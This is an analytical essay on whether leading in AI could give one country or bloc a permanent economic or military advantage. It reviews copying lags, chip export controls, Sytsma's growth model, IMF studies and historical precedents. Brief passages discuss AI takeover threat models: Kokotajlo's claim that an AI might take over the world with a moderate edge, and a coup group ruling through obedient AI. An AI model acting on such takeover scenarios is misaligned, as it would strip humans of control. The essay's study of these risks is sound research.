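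Comin and Mestieri mention missing roads and a lack of credit as possible reasons why poor countries use technologies less, but they don't try to explain the difference. Low wages are another possible reason. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself after 1,000 hours if it replaces a worker who earns $30 an hour. If the worker earns $1 an hour, it takes 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years of nonstop work. An employer in a poor country might therefore have little reason to buy the robot, even if they know exactly how to use it.

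The poorest countries produce little of the world's output, so this has a limited effect on the leader's share of it. The leader has to outgrow the countries that are good at copying. By the IMF's figures, China and the advanced economies other than the United States together produce about 44 percent of world output at PPP, three times the American share. They already have factories, engineers and savings, and several became rich by adopting technology from abroad.

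Even so, a 15-year delay would be long enough for the leader if growth were fast, since it is slightly longer than the 14-year lead in Davidson's example. The outcome therefore depends a lot on whether these countries would need anything like 15 years to copy AI and robots.

### Would copying speed up too?

Davidson expects a lot of technology to spread to other countries by default. If the United States led in AI, its companies would compete fiercely to sell their services to factories abroad. Once American AI had shown German workers how to build better robots, Germany would already have the technology.

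In the public exchange about the essay, Kokotajlo agreed that companies would sell abroad, but thought rivals would copy their products too late to catch up. They would need months or years to take a new product apart, work out how it was made and set up their own production. If the leader was meanwhile progressing 100 times faster than today, the copy would be obsolete before it went on sale.

Suppose a follower takes two years to copy the leader's technology. At today's pace of progress, the follower stays two years behind. If the leader progresses ten times faster and copying still takes two years, the gap grows to what would now be 20 years of progress. If copying also becomes ten times faster, it takes about ten weeks, and the gap is again two years of progress at today's pace. In general, the gap is L × p / c years of progress at today's pace, where L is the number of years copying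 takes today, p is how many times faster the leader progresses, and c is how many times faster copying becomes.

| Leader's pace | Progress missed if copying still takes 2 years | Progress missed if copying is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 10 times today's | 20 years | 2 years |
| 100 times today's | 200 years | 20 years |

At the 30-year doubling time of recent history, 20 years of progress multiplies output by about 1.6, and 200 years multiplies it by about 100. At ten times today's pace, a two-year copying lag would put a follower 20 years of progress behind, which would not make the leader economically dominant over an equally large follower. At 100 times today's pace, the same lag would equal 200 years of progress and could make the leader dominant, but only if copying stayed about as slow as it is now. A much smaller gap might matter in a war, since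 Kokotajlo thinks a 30-year lead in technology has sometimes been enough to take over the world.

Davidson did not see why copying should stay slow, since a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, he argued, it should speed up copying at least as much. But he was assuming that other countries would have powerful AI too, while Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader would have superintelligence for months, and perhaps years. Kokotajlo agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil each had their own superintelligent workforce, copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

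They also discussed what would happen if Germany used Chinese AI that was six months behind American AI. Kokotajlo estimated from *AI 2027* that when American AI was speeding up research 100-fold, the AI of a project six months behind would not yet match the best human researchers. Later in the scenario, the leader would still be doing research about 100 times faster than a project six months behind. Davidson accepted that reverse engineering might then be too slow for Germany to catch up, at least until software progress slowed and Germany got AI about as good as America's.

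But Germany might not have to use Chinese AI. If two American companies had about equally good AI, competition could lead them to rent their best systems to German firms for almost any purpose, including copying American products. Even a single American AI company might do so if it made its money by selling access, because the copied products would belong to other American firms. Davidson thought such a company would refuse to help only if it had developed the products itself. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore much stronger if the leader doesn't rent out its best AI.

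Kokotajlo also expected fewer leaks. In 2019 he argued only that spying and leaking would not become 10 or 100 times faster, because people would still work in ordinary companies and governments. By 2025 he had gone further, arguing that once AI systems did all the research, no human employee would know the important secrets, so a foreign government would have nobody to recruit. He thought the company could easily stop its AI systems from leaking, and that its more advanced AI would help protect it from hackers.

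Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought that most technology spreads through sales and publications. A company staffed by AI researchers would also have a new weakness, because a thief who copied the right files and had enough chips to run them could acquire much of the workforce at once.

Kokotajlo added that people might be unable to understand a superintelligent AI's designs, or might find the manufacturing too delicate to reproduce. Nobody can test the claim about designs yet, but the one about manufacturing has a parallel in ASML, which sells its chipmaking machines to other companies and still has a near-monopoly on them.

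### How far behind are rivals now?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. For each day from January to May, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months earlier under a stricter test that required the open model to have a higher estimated score. A similar study had found a lag of three months between 2023 and October 2025.

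Most of the best open models come from China, but open and Chinese models are not the same group. Epoch AI compared the countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking skills, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI warned that open models might not match the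 large jumps that two newer closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in the spring. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own measure of cyber skills.

These figures may understate the real gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train them with the public tests in mind. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But people who run private tests often use Chinese models through outside providers, which may make the models look worse than they are. The gap may also be larger because American companies don't always release their best models, and outsiders can't test the ones they hold back.

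A leader's advantage can also be larger at times than its average lead. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one lab pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. A leader whose AI began improving itself just after such a breakthrough would start with more than the average lead.

### What a lag of a few months implies

A lag that seems unimportant now could become decisive if the leader's progress sped up but copying did not. If copying still took four months while the leader progressed ten times faster than now, the follower would be behind by about three years of progress at today's pace. If the leader progressed 100 times faster, the gap would be 33 years.

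But the lag might not stay at four months. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to a gap of eight points on its capability index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress became ten times faster, followers who stayed eight points behind would lag by only about 12 days, while followers who stayed four months behind would trail by 80 points. We can't tell from the data which is more likely, because nobody has observed progress at anything like that speed. Followers with good AI of their own would keep the lag closer to 12 days. But leading companies can run more of the best AI on their own research, which would keep the lag closer to four months. Epoch AI expects this to become a substantial advantage in the next few years.

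The lag between models is also a poor measure of how much work each country's AI can do. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that country can run about ten times as many digital workers. And a country that matches the leader's model still has to build the robots and factories that Davidson's argument depends on. So a rival could be only months behind in its best model but years behind in production. It could also be ahead in production, as China is now in manufacturing.

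### What chip controls have achieved

The United States already tries to slow China by restricting exports of advanced AI chips. These controls limit how much computing power Chinese researchers can use to act on what they learn about American models, though they don't stop them from learning it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference. Distillation probably shrinks the gap severalfold, but published ideas help both sides. A company that learns of a breakthrough on the day of its release may also still need about three months to train its own version.

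The controls have limited China's AI industry without leaving it far behind. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Commission, which advises the American Congress, Luong (2026) finds that Chinese labs work close to the frontier despite significant shortages of computing power. Luong credits their decision to publish most of their models, which lets others build on and improve them. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The October 2026 estimate put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber skills, which is about the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023.

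It is hard to say how much the controls have changed the gap. Chinese companies can get around them by smuggling chips or renting computing power through the cloud, and in April Epoch AI guessed that the overall difference in computing power had not changed much. It thought the gap in capabilities was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, since American companies are building enormous data centres and China is behind in making its own chips. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may actually be widening. In the longer run, China could make enough good chips of its own that the controls would matter much less.

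### What it would take to block copying

To outgrow the world in Davidson's scenario, the leading country would have to do much more than restrict chips. Its government would have to stop companies from selling many AI services and new products abroad, even though each sale would raise the country's output. It would also have to restrict what researchers published, keep foreign companies from training on its models' answers, and guard against spies and hackers. Secrecy is easiest for a company that doesn't need customers. In 2019 Kokotajlo gave the example of DeepMind, which had never made a profit and relied on its parent company's money. He imagined that the leading AI companies would at some point "go quiet" and keep their discoveries to themselves, supported by huge investments or government funding. A country would find this harder. Kokotajlo recalled that England tried to keep its early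 industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise.

Other countries could also retaliate by withholding their own discoveries. Kokotajlo thought they would struggle to do this in AI, because AI research depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face, and because withholding discoveries is harder to organise than a trade embargo. The threat is more serious for an entire economy, since the leader also learns from foreign chipmakers, machine builders and scientists.

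Davidson doubts that the United States, as it is now, would make such an effort. American companies compete with one another, and each would lobby to keep its foreign customers. Many Americans would also object to cutting off trade with other democracies and making everyone poorer, including themselves, so that their country could dominate. He therefore expects a serious attempt from one of two sources.

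A small group that had seized power might want to dominate for its own sake. If obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy for it, the group could forbid profitable sales without having to persuade companies or voters. This would require both a successful coup and AI that reliably followed the group's orders.

Davidson thinks the other source, an alliance, is more likely. The United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries, for ideological reasons or for national security, by extending the current chip controls to AGI. A bloc led by China could do the same if China led in AI. An alliance has a better reason to act than a single democracy, and it would lose less trade because its members could keep trading with one another. But its members would also have to share much of the technology, so it would have more companies to police and more people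 who could leak. AGI would also be harder to control than chips, because advanced chips come from a few factories, while a company can sell AI services over the internet to customers in almost any country.

How long the secrecy has to last depends on how fast the bloc grows. If its output doubled every two years, it would have to keep its rivals about 14 years behind to dominate them, and few governments could keep that much secret for that long. If its output doubled every four weeks, a six-month lead would be enough.

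## When does a growth model predict a permanent gap?

Copying shrinks a lead, but being ahead also brings income and experience that can enlarge it. In a report for RAND, Sytsma built a model of two blocs to work out which effect is stronger. The model is set in a world that already has AGI able to do any human job.

### Three gaps and the forces that change them

The model tracks the leader's advantage in technology (how good its AI systems are), deployment (how much of its economy's work they do) and hardware (the chips, data centres and electricity that run them). It measures each advantage as a gap, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's, and 4.6 means it is 100 times the follower's.

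If x is the technology gap, z the deployment gap, h the hardware gap and y the gap in income per head, the equations are:

- Yearly change in x = λx × x + β × z
- Yearly change in z = ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h)
- Yearly change in h = μ × y + λh × h

In the first equation, λx is negative if the follower closes a fixed fraction of the technology gap each year by copying and by its own research. If λx is −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years. If λx is positive, the leader uses its better AI to improve AI faster than the follower can catch up, so the gap widens by itself. The leader also learns from using AI, and β measures how much a lead in deployment adds to its lead in technology.

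The second equation describes deployment. Better AI is worth using in more places, and ρ measures this effect. The follower also adopts AI, at the rate λz. The term with τ applies only when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, because the leader can't run more AI than its hardware allows. In that case the leader also learns only from the AI it actually runs, so h replaces z in the first equation.

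In the third equation, a richer bloc can spend more on hardware (μ), while the follower builds hardware of its own (λh).

If investment responds quickly, the income gap is x + z, or x + h when hardware is scarce. If investment responds slowly, 70 percent of that gap appears at once and the rest follows as the leader adds buildings and equipment, so slow investment delays a widening gap but does not stop it.

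Sytsma gives the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which all three gaps grow for reasons outside the equations. This boost then fades, and the feedback determines how the gaps change afterward.

### Three ways a lead can feed itself

The simplest route to a permanent gap is self-improving technology, where λx is above 0. If λx is 0.1, the technology gap grows by 10 percent a year even if the leader learns nothing from deployment. The follower's AI may also improve itself, but the leader's improves faster because it is more advanced, as in Davidson's argument. Sytsma counts any positive λx as an intelligence explosion, although at 0.01 the gap would take 69 years to double.

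A lead can also grow when λx and λz are both negative, through what Sytsma calls a flywheel between deployment and technology. Suppose the deployment gap is z. Learning adds βz a year to the technology gap, and catching up removes a fixed fraction of it, so the technology gap settles where the two balance, at βz/|λx|. A technology gap of that size adds ρβz/|λx| a year to deployment, while the follower's adoption removes |λz|z. The deployment gap therefore grows if

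β × ρ > λx × λz

The right-hand side is positive because it is the product of two negative numbers. So neither gap has to sustain itself, as long as each adds enough to the other.

When hardware is scarce, the leader has to spend its extra income on more of it. The technology gap now settles at βh/|λx|, and the income gap is that plus h. Spending adds μ times the income gap to the hardware gap each year, and the follower's own building removes |λh|h. The hardware gap grows if

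β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

This assumes that λh + μ is negative, so spending alone could not keep the hardware gap growing. On this route, the follower can copy the leader's technology fairly freely and still fall behind, because the leader can afford more and more hardware.

### Two worked examples

Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of made-up values. In the set he calls "stable gap", all three catch-up rates are moderate and the feedback is fairly weak. In "development flywheel", the follower catches up faster, but the feedback between technology and deployment is very strong. The table rows labelled "Long-run change in the gaps" show how fast the gaps, measured in logarithms, would eventually grow or shrink.

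| | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.15 each | −0.20 each |
| β, ρ and μ | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.05 | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.10 |
| Plentiful hardware: feedback against catch-up | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.81 against 0.04 |
| Long-run change in the gaps | Grow 13% a year | Grow 70% a year |
| Scarce hardware: feedback against catch-up | 0.010 against 0.015 | 0.09 against 0.02 |
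| Long-run change in the gaps | Shrink 2% a year | Grow 15% a year |

For the stable gap with scarce hardware, for example, the feedback is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010, and the catch-up is −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015. The catch-up is larger, but by so little that the gaps would take about 32 years to halve. The gap looks permanent over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates, although it is slowly closing.

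If hardware were plentiful, the gaps between the same two blocs would grow. But the leader's deployment would grow faster than its supply of hardware, so the leader would eventually run short. In the development flywheel, this shortage slows the leader, but the gaps still double every four and a half years, compared with about every year if hardware were unlimited.

### What 4,000 simulations found

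Nobody has measured most of these quantities for an economy with AGI, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. For example, β and ρ could each range from 0 to 1, because there is no evidence on either. He counted how often the leader's income per head reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started level, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio. A leader that then spent a tenth of its output on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

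| Head start | Gap eventually closes | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but has almost no effect on whether the gap closes, since that depends on the feedback. The gaps that close do so mainly because hardware is scarce. With unlimited hardware and the same ranges, only about 5 percent of gaps would close.

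Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had self-improving technology. Another 80 reached it through hardware spending, and only two through the deployment flywheel, because deployment usually outgrew the available hardware. In a summary of the report, Sytsma puts the median time to that gap at about ten years with self-improving technology and about 14.5 years without it, and says some runs with self-improving technology took as little as three years.

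These percentages depend on the range of λx that Sytsma sampled, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5 percent of the runs had self-improving technology from the start. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the others. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but thought self-improvement had a 10 percent chance of outpacing catch-up would expect a 100-fold gap in about 13 percent of cases instead of half.

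The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Eth and Davidson estimated that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and Sytsma used a figure of four. He assumed that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Under these assumptions the technology gap widens by about 0.53 a year, which he rounded down. That estimate describes a steady gain, but the model multiplies λx by the existing gap, so the gain accelerates. A value of 0.50 widens the gap by 0.50 a year only when the leader's technology is already nearly three times as good. The gap widens more slowly than the estimate implies before that point, and faster after it.

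Between 16 and 38 percent of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap. After 20 years, the leader in these runs was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower, which is about the gap a three-month head start alone would produce with mid-range parameter values. By Sytsma's definition, these leaders have a decisive economic advantage because the gap is set to keep growing, but a government looking at the income figures would have trouble telling that advantage from an ordinary lead.

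### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma reran the simulations that had reached a 100-fold gap, starting when the leader became five times as rich as the follower, and had the follower try to hold the leader back. He tested two policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build data centres, which slows its research and its hardware spending. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI.

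| Policy begun at a fivefold gap | 100-fold gap avoided, with self-improvement | 100-fold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

In runs where strong denial did not prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving technology and 6.9 years without it. The last column is based on only about 80 runs.

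The poor results against self-improving technology depend partly on how strong Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. Since the positive values of λx run up to 0.50, this makes λx negative in only about one case in eight, close to the 11.5 percent in the table. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would have done better, but a follower might not be able to carry it out. The model leaves out both what the follower would lose through denial and whether a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could enforce it.

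Sytsma concludes that weak action taken early works better than strong action taken late. His results support this only in part. When the leader's technology improved itself, strong denial succeeded about 25 percent of the time if it began early, twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. But without self-improvement, the exact timing of strong denial mattered little as long as it began fairly early, and strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

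The equations also contain no point of no return. If all three gaps were ten times as large, each would change ten times as fast, but in the same direction. So a policy that can shrink a twofold gap can eventually shrink a fiftyfold one, and a policy that is too weak will only delay the leader, however early it begins. Acting early helps in the simulations because the gap is then further from 100-fold, and only gaps that reach that size within 20 years are counted. Some of the gaps counted as avoided may therefore only have been postponed. A stronger reason to act early, which the model leaves out, is that a real follower that waited might become too poor to act.

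### How the equations favour extreme outcomes

The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so doubling a gap squares the ratio. A leader that is five times as rich as the follower becomes 25 times as rich when the income gap doubles, and 625 times as rich when it doubles again. In the development flywheel with scarce hardware, the leader grows about 25 percentage points a year faster than the follower when it is five times as rich, and about 71 points faster when it is 100 times as rich. With λx at 0.50, a leader 100 times as rich would multiply its income relative to the follower's at least tenfold every year.

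The equations allow this because they include no limits from land or energy and no slowdown as technology approaches what is physically possible. A predicted 100-fold gap may therefore result more from the form of the equations than from the effects of AI. The conditions for a gap to start growing are more reliable, because they don't depend on what happens once the gap is enormous.

The follower also closes the same fraction of the logarithmic gap each year, however far behind it is. Sytsma notes that copying might speed up when the gap is large, because there is more to gain. The gap would then start to grow in fewer cases, and it would level off at a very large size instead of growing forever.

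In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), a country that imports its AI moves towards the world's best technology at a speed proportional to the remaining distance, measured in ordinary units instead of logarithms. If the importer closes 15 percent of the distance each year and the best technology improves by 3 percent a year, the importer settles at about 83 percent of the leader's level. If the best technology improves by 30 percent a year, it settles at a third. In both cases the percentage gap is permanent but stops growing. For the leader to stay 100 times ahead, its technology would have to improve by almost 1,500 percent a year.

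The difference comes from how much a country far behind the leader gains by copying. At the same 15 percent rate, if a follower's technology is 100 times worse than the leader's, copying adds about 69 percentage points to its annual growth in Sytsma's equations and almost 1,500 in the other model. No poor country today catches up at close to either rate. The equations may therefore overstate the gains from copying for followers that lack the institutions and skills to use new technology, and understate them for capable rivals that would copy more intensively as they fell behind.

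The assumption that AI can replace people at every task also favours large gaps. Sytsma derives a version in which AI and people are imperfect substitutes, and finds that a gap can still grow without limit, though perhaps more slowly. In that version, human labour matters less and less as a country deploys more AI. The version does not cover the tighter bottlenecks that Benjamin Jones described, where tasks that only people can do hold back everything else. With such bottlenecks, a lead in deployment could add only a limited amount to the leader's income, although a lead in technology that also made people more productive could still grow.

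Sytsma says his results are conditional, not a forecast. He assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want, that the strength of each feedback never changes, and that each bloc uses its resources efficiently. His model leaves out alliances, third countries and trade in AI services. Such trade might give the follower less reason to develop its own services. He also says a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent, because the conditions that sustain it can change.

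### Models without a runaway gap

In Sytsma's equations, the follower can catch up with the leader but never overtake it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long countries could maintain agreements to restrain AI, allows the follower to overtake. In that model, the follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through what spreads from the leader. Its research speeds up as its AI improves, just as the leader's does, and if it gets ahead, it has nothing left to copy.

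That model also gives two ways to measure a lead in time. The first is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the second is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. A follower with fewer researchers might need a year to cover what the leader covered in six months, in which case the lead would be six months by the first measure and a year by the second.

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper, uses a far more detailed model of the world economy and finds far smaller gaps. It estimates how much AI will raise each region's productivity based on three factors: the share of jobs AI could affect, how prepared the region is to adopt AI, and whether it has access to it. It then calculates the effect on output, including the effects of extra investment and of changes in trade and exchange rates.

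In the more optimistic scenario, AI raises American output by 5.4 percent after ten years, compared with 3.5 percent in China and 2.7 percent in low-income countries. In the more cautious scenario, the gains are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.9 percent. Even in the optimistic scenario, the American economy would grow only about 2 percent relative to China's, and the American share of world output would rise by about a third of a percentage point.

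Cerutti and colleagues also model a case where poorer countries cannot get enough advanced chips and data, by halving the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. The effect on American growth is then more than three times the effect in low-income countries. Better preparation narrows the differences between countries but does not remove them.

The gap stays small in this model partly because Cerutti and colleagues decide in advance how much AI will raise productivity. A country that gets richer can invest more, but this does not make its AI improve faster, so the model lacks the loops that drive Sytsma's results. They also start from estimates for AI that replaces or assists with only some tasks. The paper is therefore better evidence about the next ten years without AGI than about the case Sytsma studies. It may also underestimate China's gains,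 which are smaller in the model because fewer Chinese workers have jobs that AI could affect. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that AI could improve factory robots by more than these job figures suggest.

*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a later IMF publication, gives more weight to the possibility of a lasting gap. It reports on a December 2025 workshop where about 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff discussed two scenarios. In both, AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s, but it spread slowly in one and very quickly in the other. The participants expected advanced economies, especially the United States, to gain the most in either case. They thought that a few dominant AI companies and growing rivalry between governments could permanently widen global inequality unless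 policy adapted.

The participants also described a process that Sytsma's model leaves out. Robots could make cheap labour less valuable, so manufacturers might move production back to rich countries, and investors might move their money to places with reliable electricity and strong institutions. A follower would then lose some of the capital it needed to catch up, and the export industries that earlier followers used to grow. But this was the workshop's judgement, and nobody there calculated the size of the effect. Barhoumi and colleagues also write that intelligence explosions are "not inevitable", because new ideas get harder to find and researchers still have to check that the ideas work.

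## What happened when countries pulled far ahead in the past?

Nobody can check a model like Sytsma's against an economy with AGI, but historians have measured leads that countries gained without it. Five cases bear on the debate over AI: Britain in the industrial revolution, Britain's first war with China, the Spanish conquests in the Americas, the United States after 1945 and the 1991 Gulf War. For each, the relevant questions are how large the lead was in output and in technology, what power it brought, and how long it lasted.

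### Britain in the industrial revolution

In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, the economic historian Angus Maddison (2003) estimates that Britain produced 2.9 percent of world output in 1700, 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9.0 percent in 1870. Between 1820 and 1870 the British economy grew by about 2 percent a year, while the world economy grew by 0.9 percent. After 1870 the rest of the world grew slightly faster than Britain, whose share fell to 8.2 percent by 1913. Although Britain started the industrial revolution, it produced less than a tenth of world output in every year Maddison covers, not counting its colonies.

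The older figures are rough. Broadberry writes in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* that Maddison's pre-1870 data contain a lot of "guesstimation". But the error would have to be enormous for Britain's true share to be close to half.

Britain's lead in manufacturing was much larger. Estimates by the historian Paul Bairoch, cited in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, show Britain's share of world manufacturing rising from 1.9 percent in 1750 to 4.3 percent in 1800 and 22.9 percent in 1880. Between 1800 and 1860, British manufacturing grew almost three percentage points a year faster than manufacturing in the rest of the world. Britain's share of total output rose less because most of what the world produced was still food and other goods that the new machines did not make. A country that led in AI might similarly have most of the world's data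 centres but a much smaller share of world output for a while.

Bairoch also estimated how industrialised each country was per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* gives these figures:

| | 1750 | 1830 | 1860 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10 | 25 | 64 | 100 | 115 |
| United States | 4 | 14 | 21 | 69 | 126 |
| Germany | 8 | 9 | 15 | 52 | 85 |
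| China | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

In 1860 the United States was more than 40 years behind Britain, at an industrial level Britain had passed before 1820. It overtook Britain some time between 1900 and 1913. Germany did not overtake Britain, but it rose from less than a quarter of the British level to about three quarters. China fell further behind throughout. Britain's lead therefore lasted far longer over countries that could not copy its industry than over those that could.

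The lead was also slow to build. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Zhai, 2025) traces north-western Europe's growth after 1700 to a process that began in the fourteenth century, with productivity rising strongly in Britain after the Black Death and again from the mid-seventeenth century.

Britain gained the world's strongest navy and a huge empire, but it could never dictate to France, Russia or the United States. It could coerce China, though China had a much larger economy than any of those three.

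### How Britain defeated a larger economy

The First Opium War began in 1839, after Chinese officials destroyed opium that British merchants had brought to Canton. Britain sent a fleet and several thousand soldiers. Its force included the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that could travel up shallow rivers and fire on forts that sailing warships could not easily reach. Many Chinese soldiers still fought with matchlock guns, bows and spears. In 1842 China agreed to give up Hong Kong Island, open five ports to British trade and pay a large sum in silver.

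China's economy was almost four times the size of Britain's in 1840, assuming output in both countries changed at a steady rate between Maddison's estimates for 1820 and 1870. China probably manufactured more too, since Bairoch's figures show Britain catching up only around 1860. A government that compared the two sides by either total would have expected China to win the First Opium War.

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that such totals are misleading because they count a country's assets without subtracting its liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but it also has to be fed, housed and policed, and a state can fight only with what is left over. Beckley's rough measure of this remainder is output multiplied by output per person. If two countries have the same output but one has four times as many people, the more populous country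 scores a quarter as much.

Applied to Maddison's figures, the measure gives these results:

| | 1820 | About 1840 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's output, relative to Britain's | 6.3 times | 3.9 times | 1.9 times |
| Britain's output per person, relative to China's | 2.8 times | 3.8 times | 6.0 times |
| Output times output per person | China ahead, 2.2 to 1 | About equal | Britain ahead, 3.2 to 1 |

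Subtracting what people need to survive from what they produce shows why population matters so much. Suppose each person needed $400 a year in 1990 prices, the lowest income in Maddison's tables. In 1840 China had about 370 million people with an average income of about $570, which left roughly $64 billion. Britain had about 25 million people with an average income of about $2,200, which left roughly $44 billion. China's lead falls from almost four to one in total income to less than one and a half to one in what was left over, because most of what its people produced went to keeping them alive.

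Later data favour Britain more. A 2018 update of Maddison's database, as reported by the economics blog Northern Economist, puts China's output in 1820 at $325 billion and Britain's at $69 billion, in 2011 prices. Those figures reduce China's 1820 lead on Beckley's measure to about 1.2 to 1. If the balance then shifted as quickly as it does in the older data, Britain led by nearly 2 to 1 when the war began.

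Even a 2 to 1 advantage would not explain such an easy victory on the other side of the world. British ships could choose where to attack, while China had to defend a long coast. Britain wanted trade and a port rather than control of China, and controlling China would have taken a far larger army. The technology gap was also very wide. By Bairoch's figures, China in 1830 was less industrialised per person than Britain had been in 1750.

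China did not close the gap for more than a century. From 1865 to 1895, during the Self-Strengthening Movement, its government tried to build the industry it needed to defend itself. According to the Hoover Institution's *The Puzzle of Prosperity*, these efforts were too small and came too late, and Japan, which was industrialising fast, invaded China repeatedly. China's share of world output fell from 32.9 percent in 1820 to 4.5 percent in 1950. Britain kept Hong Kong until 1997, long after losing its own economic lead.

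Beckley's measure probably exaggerates differences in power in a world with AGI. If populations stay the same, it squares any change in relative output, so a tenfold lead in output becomes a hundredfold lead in power. But in a country that produced a hundred times what its people needed to survive, subtracting those needs would remove only 1 percent of output, and total output would again be a reasonable guide to what the state could use. Subtracting consumption would still matter if voters insisted on consuming most of what the machines made.

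### The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

The conquests in the Americas are even clearer examples of military success that did not depend on economic size, because the invading forces were tiny. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes how Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until a revolt drove the Spanish out with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 and captured the city. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor in an ambush at their first meeting.

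Spain was not much larger than Mexico in 1500. Maddison estimates that its output was about 1.4 times Mexico's and its population slightly smaller. Only a small part of Spain's resources went into the conquests. Cortés was acting illegally, and he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that the governor had sent to arrest him.

The Spanish had steel armour, horses and guns, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He argues that the Spanish also had an advantage in what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning. They had learned about conquest in the Canary Islands and then from one another, while the people they attacked had never faced anything like them. He concludes that an AI might need only a moderate advantage in technology and strategy to take over the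 world, not godlike technology.

Historians put more weight on two other causes, disease and local allies. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argues that European diseases and divisions among the native peoples explain much of the outcome, along with steel weapons. Kokotajlo's own figures support the point about allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spanish made up about 1 percent of his army at most. Many of the native warriors came from Tlaxcala, a city long hostile to the Aztecs. It would be nearly as accurate to call the conquest a war among Mexican states that the Spanish joined and then exploited, since they later broke their treaties with their allies.

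The Spanish also wrote many of the surviving accounts. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, that the Spanish presented the conquest as a just war and described the native population as childlike. Such accounts are likely to exaggerate what a few clever Europeans achieved.

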